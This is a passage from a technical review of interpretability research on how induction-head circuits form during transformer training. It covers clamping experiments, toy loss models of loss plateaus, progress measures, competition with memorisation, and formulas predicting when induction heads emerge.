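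A transfer test gives some evidence that the mechanism is general. Gonon and colleagues froze all the attention and feed-forward layers of a trained model, replaced its input and output maps, and trained the new maps on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model received two characters with random labels and had to label a copy of one of them. It reached 90% accuracy with less than a third of the computation that a new model needed. The task is easy, since copying one of the two labels at random would be right half the time, but the frozen layers had never been trained on images or labels.

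For their mathematical analysis, Gonon and colleagues reduced the model to a single merged matrix W_KQ. They replaced the first layer with an exact shift of the keys by one position, fixed the value matrix at its correct value and made the match exact. The score margin is the difference between the score of the correct source and that of a competitor. They prove that if gradient descent brings the training loss to zero, and some further technical conditions hold, the direction of W_KQ converges to the one that gives the largest minimum margin for its size, while its size keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of steps.

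The growth is slow. Late in training, ten times as many steps add about 1.15 to the smallest margin, which cuts the closest competitor's relative attention by a factor of about three. The growth is one reason match strengths can become large enough to concentrate attention almost completely on one source, since softmax attention reaches 100% only in the limit. In some runs, the direction still differed noticeably from the predicted one when training stopped. Language models usually train with weight decay, which would limit the growth.

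The analysis covers only how the second head sharpens its match once the shifted keys are available. It doesn't address how K-composition forms, because the previous-token head is already in place and has no other function. In a language model, both heads learn at the same time, and the keys contain much more than a clean copy of the previous token.

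## Training experiments on how the circuit forms

A previous-token head doesn't lower the loss on repeated random text until a later head reads its output, and the later head has nothing to match until that output exists. Gradient descent adjusts each weight based on how the loss would change if all the other weights stayed fixed, so at the start of training neither head creates much gradient for the other. The pair still forms, usually after a long period in which the loss hardly changes, followed by a steep fall.

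### Why the loss stays flat and then falls

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* explains this shape with a toy model in which three vectors have to be learned together, because only their product matters. The same thing happens with three single numbers. Let the loss be ½(1 − abc)², so that the product abc should reach 1. Gradient descent then changes a at the rate

(1 − abc) bc

and b and c in the same way. If all three numbers start at 0.01, each grows at a rate of only about 0.0001. If c is already 1, the rate for a is about 0.01, and if b and c are both 1, it is about 1. The next table gives the time the product needs, in arbitrary units, when each unlearned number starts at 0.01 and the others are fixed at 1.

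| Numbers still to learn | Time to reach 0.1 | Time from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Two | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Three | 98 | 2.0 |

The final climb takes about the same time in every row, but the wait beforehand becomes far longer. A sudden drop in loss can therefore come from several parts of the circuit that would each improve smoothly if the others were already in place. Fixing some parts beforehand and training the rest should show which parts these are.

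### Clamping parts of the circuit

The researchers trained a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, a 64-dimensional residual stream, rotary position encoding and layer normalisation. Each training sequence contained two images, each followed by a label, and then one of the images again. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the correct answer is 0. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to read them from the context. Choosing one of the two labels at random would be right half the time.

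The experiments used a method called clamping, which replaces chosen activations with ideal ones at every training step while gradients train the rest of the model. To clamp matching, for example, the researchers made one second-layer head put all its attention on the correct label. To clamp copying, they turned that head's attention scores on the two labels directly into the model's logits for those labels.

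Copying weights from a finished model, though simpler, gave misleading results because a second layer learned much faster on top of a finished first layer if both had started from the same random weights. Models can store the record of the previous token in many different subspaces, and the starting weights influence which one they use.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
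|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Exact previous-token attention in one head | The rest | Much the same |
| The first layer's attention and output | Matching and copying | Sharper fall, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | Short plateau, then a fall of about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |
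| The first layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

From these runs, the researchers identified three interacting subcircuits:

- The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- The induction head reads its queries and keys from the right directions and matches identical tokens.
- The induction head reads its values from the right directions and turns the attended label into a prediction.

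Surprisingly, supplying perfect previous-token attention barely helped (second row of the table). The model still had to learn to write the previous token and to read it. Clamping the first layer's output as well as its attention removed both problems, and made the task easier than a perfect previous-token head would. The second layer computed attention from only the previous tokens and values from only the current tokens, so the induction head never had to separate the two in a shared residual stream.

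No run in the table leaves only the first layer to learn, so the claim that this subcircuit would also improve smoothly is an inference.

Clamping also helps explain why adding image classes or labels delayed the drop in loss. With the other subcircuits clamped, extra classes slowed matching but not copying, and extra labels did the reverse. This makes sense because extra classes require finer distinctions between the tokens the head compares, and extra labels require finer distinctions between the tokens it copies.

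### Several heads working together

The trained model had several induction heads, but it still answered 98% of the 78,400 training sequences correctly when head 1.3 was the only second-layer head left. When the researchers switched the heads on one at a time, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell at every step, whether or not they included head 1.3.

The extra heads seem to matter mainly for speed. A model trained with only head 1.3 active learned the task more slowly than the full model, but adding any one other second-layer head brought the loss curve close to the original. The heads may also correct one another's copying errors. Given perfect attention, head 1.3 made few mistakes, but a disproportionate share of them were on two of the five labels, where heads 1.1 and 1.5 almost never failed. However, on the sequences that head 1.3 got wrong in its normal state, the other heads mostly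 did worse than usual, which suggests that these sequences were harder in general.

Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 attended to the previous token. To find out which induction heads used each one, the researchers kept one head in each layer and left the second layer's values intact. Head 0.1 supported 1.3, head 0.2 supported 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and head 0.5 supported 1.1 and 1.3. The best pair, 0.2 and 1.3, reached 90% accuracy. Removing the previous-token heads one at a time had shown a strong effect only for 0.2, because the others could replace one another.

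They also removed groups of first-layer heads while holding either the second layer's attention patterns or its values at their normal settings. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| First-layer heads removed | Attention patterns kept | Values kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

The previous-token heads matter almost entirely for where the second layer attends, as the two-head account predicts. But the other five heads matter for what that layer copies, so this model relies substantially on V-composition. In Redwood's language model, by contrast, values built from the embeddings alone recovered 90% of the loss.

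In the first column, removing all eight heads does less damage than removing only the five that aren't previous-token heads. This is probably because the record of the previous token also leaks into the values, where it is the wrong thing to copy, and the other five heads normally outweigh it.

### What changes before accuracy does

In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) tracked an even smaller network through ordinary training. It had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer MLP classifier. Each sequence contained eight items, each followed by one of 32 possible labels, and ended with a new example of one of the items. The items were random vectors with added noise.

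Accuracy on new items first rose slowly and then jumped. Reddy tracked four quantities, which he calls progress measures. Two of them rose during the slow phase:

- the probability that the network predicts some label from the context, right or wrong
- the second layer's total attention to labels rather than items

The other two rose at the jump:

- the first layer's attention to the previous token
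- the second layer's attention to the correct label

In the slow phase, the network was learning to guess one of the eight labels it had just seen. That raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8 without any matching. The curves were very similar in all six training runs.

To test whether the early changes help the later ones or only come first, Reddy built a reduced model that learns only three attention parameters and the classifier. The three parameters set the first layer's attention to the previous token, the strength of the match, and the second layer's general preference for labels. Fixing the third at zero left the jump unchanged, so the jump doesn't require the preference for labels. The remaining two-parameter induction head also reproduced how the full network responded to changes in the training data.

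He then removed the slow phase from the reduced model by using only eight labels and including all of them in every sequence. Guessing a label from the context was now no better than guessing any label. Only two of six runs learned the task, and the other four settled on a poor solution. The full network also failed to learn the task reliably when there were only as many labels as pairs. Learning to predict labels from the context therefore seems to help the circuit form.

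### Three parameters learned in sequence

Reddy explains the jump with a loss function of three numbers. Write p for the strength of previous-token attention, m for the strength of the match and r for how well the classifier reads out a retrieved label (β₁, α and ξ in the paper). For eight pairs and 32 labels, the loss is

ln(1 + 7e^(−z) + 24e^(−z′))

with

y = m e^p / (e^p + 8)

z = r (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 16)

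z′ = r e^y / (e^y + 16)

Here y is the second head's score for the correct label. The correct label's logit exceeds those of the seven other labels in the context by z, and those of the 24 absent labels by z′.

If all three numbers start at zero, the loss is ln 32 (about 3.5) and only r has a gradient. Even uniform attention retrieves a blend of the labels in the context, so improving the readout makes those labels more likely than labels that are absent from the context. This can lower the loss to ln 8 (about 2.1) at best.

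A better readout then makes matching more useful. The gradient for m is zero when r is zero, and it grows about tenfold as r goes from 5 to 50. The gradient for p is proportional to m, so previous-token attention can start to grow only after matching has. Once both are growing, each strengthens the other's effect on y, and the attention on the correct label depends on y through an exponential. The correct label gets about 15% of the attention at y = 1, 56% at y = 3, and 90% at y = 5.

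With only eight labels, the term containing 24 disappears and the gradient for r starts at zero. Training then starts at a saddle point, from which some directions lead to the induction circuit and others to the poor solution, as in the reduced model's six runs.

Reddy's model and the toy product model both attribute the sudden drop to parts that depend on one another, but they differ in what happens during the plateau. In the product model, all three parts grow slowly together, while in Reddy's model one part makes useful progress first, which helps the others develop. Reddy points out that this slow phase may be unnecessary in language models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, because their readout is partly aligned from the start.

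The progress measures alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. In the clamping study, similar measures taken during normal training also made copying appear to develop in a jump, but clamping showed that copying improves smoothly when the rest of the circuit is already in place.

### Competition with memorised answers

Induction also competes with memorisation. If "Turing" usually follows "Alan", a model can store that pair in its weights and predict "Turing" without having seen the pair earlier in the text. In Reddy's network, more classes of item and more variation within each class made memorising harder and favoured induction. Repeating items of the same class within a sequence also favoured induction. When class frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, as word frequencies roughly do, the network memorised the common classes and used induction for the rest.

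In their 2026 paper, Musat and colleagues calculate the size of this effect for a two-layer model with one head per layer. Memorised pairs form first, and they remove the gradient for induction wherever memory already gives the right answer. If a fraction f_r of the tokens are too rare to memorise, and common tokens depart from their usual partner with frequency f_v, the gradient for induction shrinks to

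f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

of its original size. With both fractions at 10%, induction keeps only 19% of its gradient. Repetition works in the opposite direction. In a long context, a relevant pair that occurs b times multiplies the gradient by b, so about five occurrences would make up for the loss in this example.

### Predicting when induction heads appear in text

Real text combines all these conditions. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models, most of them with two layers, and recorded when prefix matching began to rise. With a batch of B texts of C tokens each, the number of updates before this happened was close to

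e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

For a batch of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but requires 55% more tokens. Model size had no significant effect between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986.

The constant probably doesn't carry over to very different training set-ups. Hoogland and colleagues trained a three-million-parameter model on batches of 100 texts of 1,024 tokens each. The formula puts the start of formation at about step 1,400, but the model's induction heads formed after step 8,500. That model had no MLP layers and a vocabulary a tenth the size, and the two studies also defined the start of formation differently.

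Induction heads formed earlier with longer contexts in these experiments, whereas Muşat and colleagues found that the circuit takes four times as long to form when the number of pairs doubles. The results differ because only the final token counts towards the loss in their task, so a longer sequence adds distractors without adding predictions. In ordinary text, the model predicts every token, and a longer passage also contains more repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues give a similar explanation for their disagreement with another study of recall tasks. Their models formed no induction heads with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

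They then varied repetition directly, using text generated from natural word-pair statistics. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token after a pattern "A B … A", and reliability is how often B then follows. Both had to be high enough, and the boundary was roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Forming induction heads requires a reliability of about 37% when the frequency is 10%, and about 89% when the frequency is 1%. Reliability matters more than frequency, since no model formed induction heads at a reliability of 10%, however often tokens recurred.

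Repetition alone was not enough. When the synthetic source chose each token independently of the previous one, prefix matching failed to develop even with both repetition measures set to 90%, although other measures showed some similar behaviour. In natural text, more passages with repeated pairs made induction heads strengthen faster but didn't significantly change when they started to form. This only partly fits the idea that repetition simply multiplies the gradient from the beginning.

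### Can the first layer form abruptly on its own?

The clamping runs left open how the first layer would learn if everything else were in place. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer, single-head model trained only to output the previous token. The model has no causal mask, and training rewards copying the token directly instead of through a later head.

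A Bayesian analysis predicts which attention pattern is most probable after a given number of training sequences. With softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumps from uniform attention to attention on the previous token. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the pattern also starts uniform but shifts gradually towards the previous token. Models trained with a standard optimiser followed both predictions, and the softmax models made the jump at about 300 training sequences.

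This jump happens as the data grows, not during a single training run, so it doesn't contradict the clamping results. But it weakens the assumption that each subcircuit forms smoothly in isolation, because even a previous-token head combines an attention pattern and an output that must be learned together. Lavie and colleagues leave open whether the transition would look the same in a two-layer model.

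### Which part forms first

The synthetic studies mostly agree on the order in which the circuit's parts form. In Reddy's network, the readout improves first, and matching and previous-token attention follow close together. In the clamping study's normal training runs, copying also developed before the rest of the circuit. Muşat and colleagues and Bietti and colleagues found that the output developed first, then matching, then previous-token attention. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, however, previous-token heads formed before induction heads.

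The studies clearly disagree only about whether previous-token attention comes before or after matching. Hoogland and colleagues tracked attention patterns and composition scores, which don't show when the induction heads learned to copy. Copying could have come first in their model too, since even one-layer language models learn to copy tokens from the context.

Frozen weights don't explain why the first layer doesn't develop first. Bietti and colleagues held some matrices fixed, but Reddy's full network trained all its weights, and its previous-token attention still appeared only when performance jumped. Starting every weight at zero forces an order, because the parts that form later initially have gradients of exactly zero. But the first layer also didn't develop first in Reddy's full network or the clamping study's model, which both started from random weights.

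The task is the best explanation for the order in which the heads form, as it was for the earlier synthetic models. Attention to the previous token is useful by itself in text, because it helps predict common three-token sequences, but it is not useful by itself in random pairs. One could test this by adding some predictable three-token sequences to Reddy's task. If the explanation is right, the previous-token head should then form first in the same network with the same starting weights.

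Differences in measurement may also partly obscure the order in which the circuit's parts form. In Reddy's reduced model, raising p from 0 to 1 increases attention to the previous token only from 11% to 25%. Tracking parameters can therefore reveal a change well before tracking attention patterns does.

### What training says about K-composition

Several of these models explain how K-composition forms but don't test whether training favors it over other mechanisms. Reddy's two-parameter head can match only against a record of the previous token, so K-composition is its only option. In the clamping study, the clamp on the first layer gives the second layer ready-made keys. That study also uses rotary encoding, which keeps positions out of the residual stream and so makes Q-composition through copied positions difficult.

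Reddy's full network is a better test because its residual stream has a separate dimension for every position, so the first head could in principle have found the earlier copy of the item and passed on its position. Instead, the first layer attended to the previous token in all six runs. Training therefore produced K-composition on two synthetic tasks, Reddy's and that of Muşat and colleagues, even though another solution was available. However, both tasks consist of neat pairs, and both networks had only one head per layer.

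The matching step can also form differently during training. In the clamping study, when researchers forced a head to attend only to the wrong label, the model learned to copy both labels from the context and subtract the wrong one. Such heads sometimes formed without clamping when there were only two labels. They still depend on a record of the previous token, but they attend where that token does not match the current one.

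In models with more than two layers, the initial weights help determine where the circuit forms. Musat and colleagues trained a three-layer model with one head per layer, in which the circuit could form in any two layers. A circuit in layers one and two can share its previous-token head with a circuit in layers one and three, so these two support each other, while a circuit in layers two and three competes with both. Small changes in the initial matching strengths could change which circuit prevailed. All three candidates use K-composition, so the experiment does not compare K-composition with other mechanisms.
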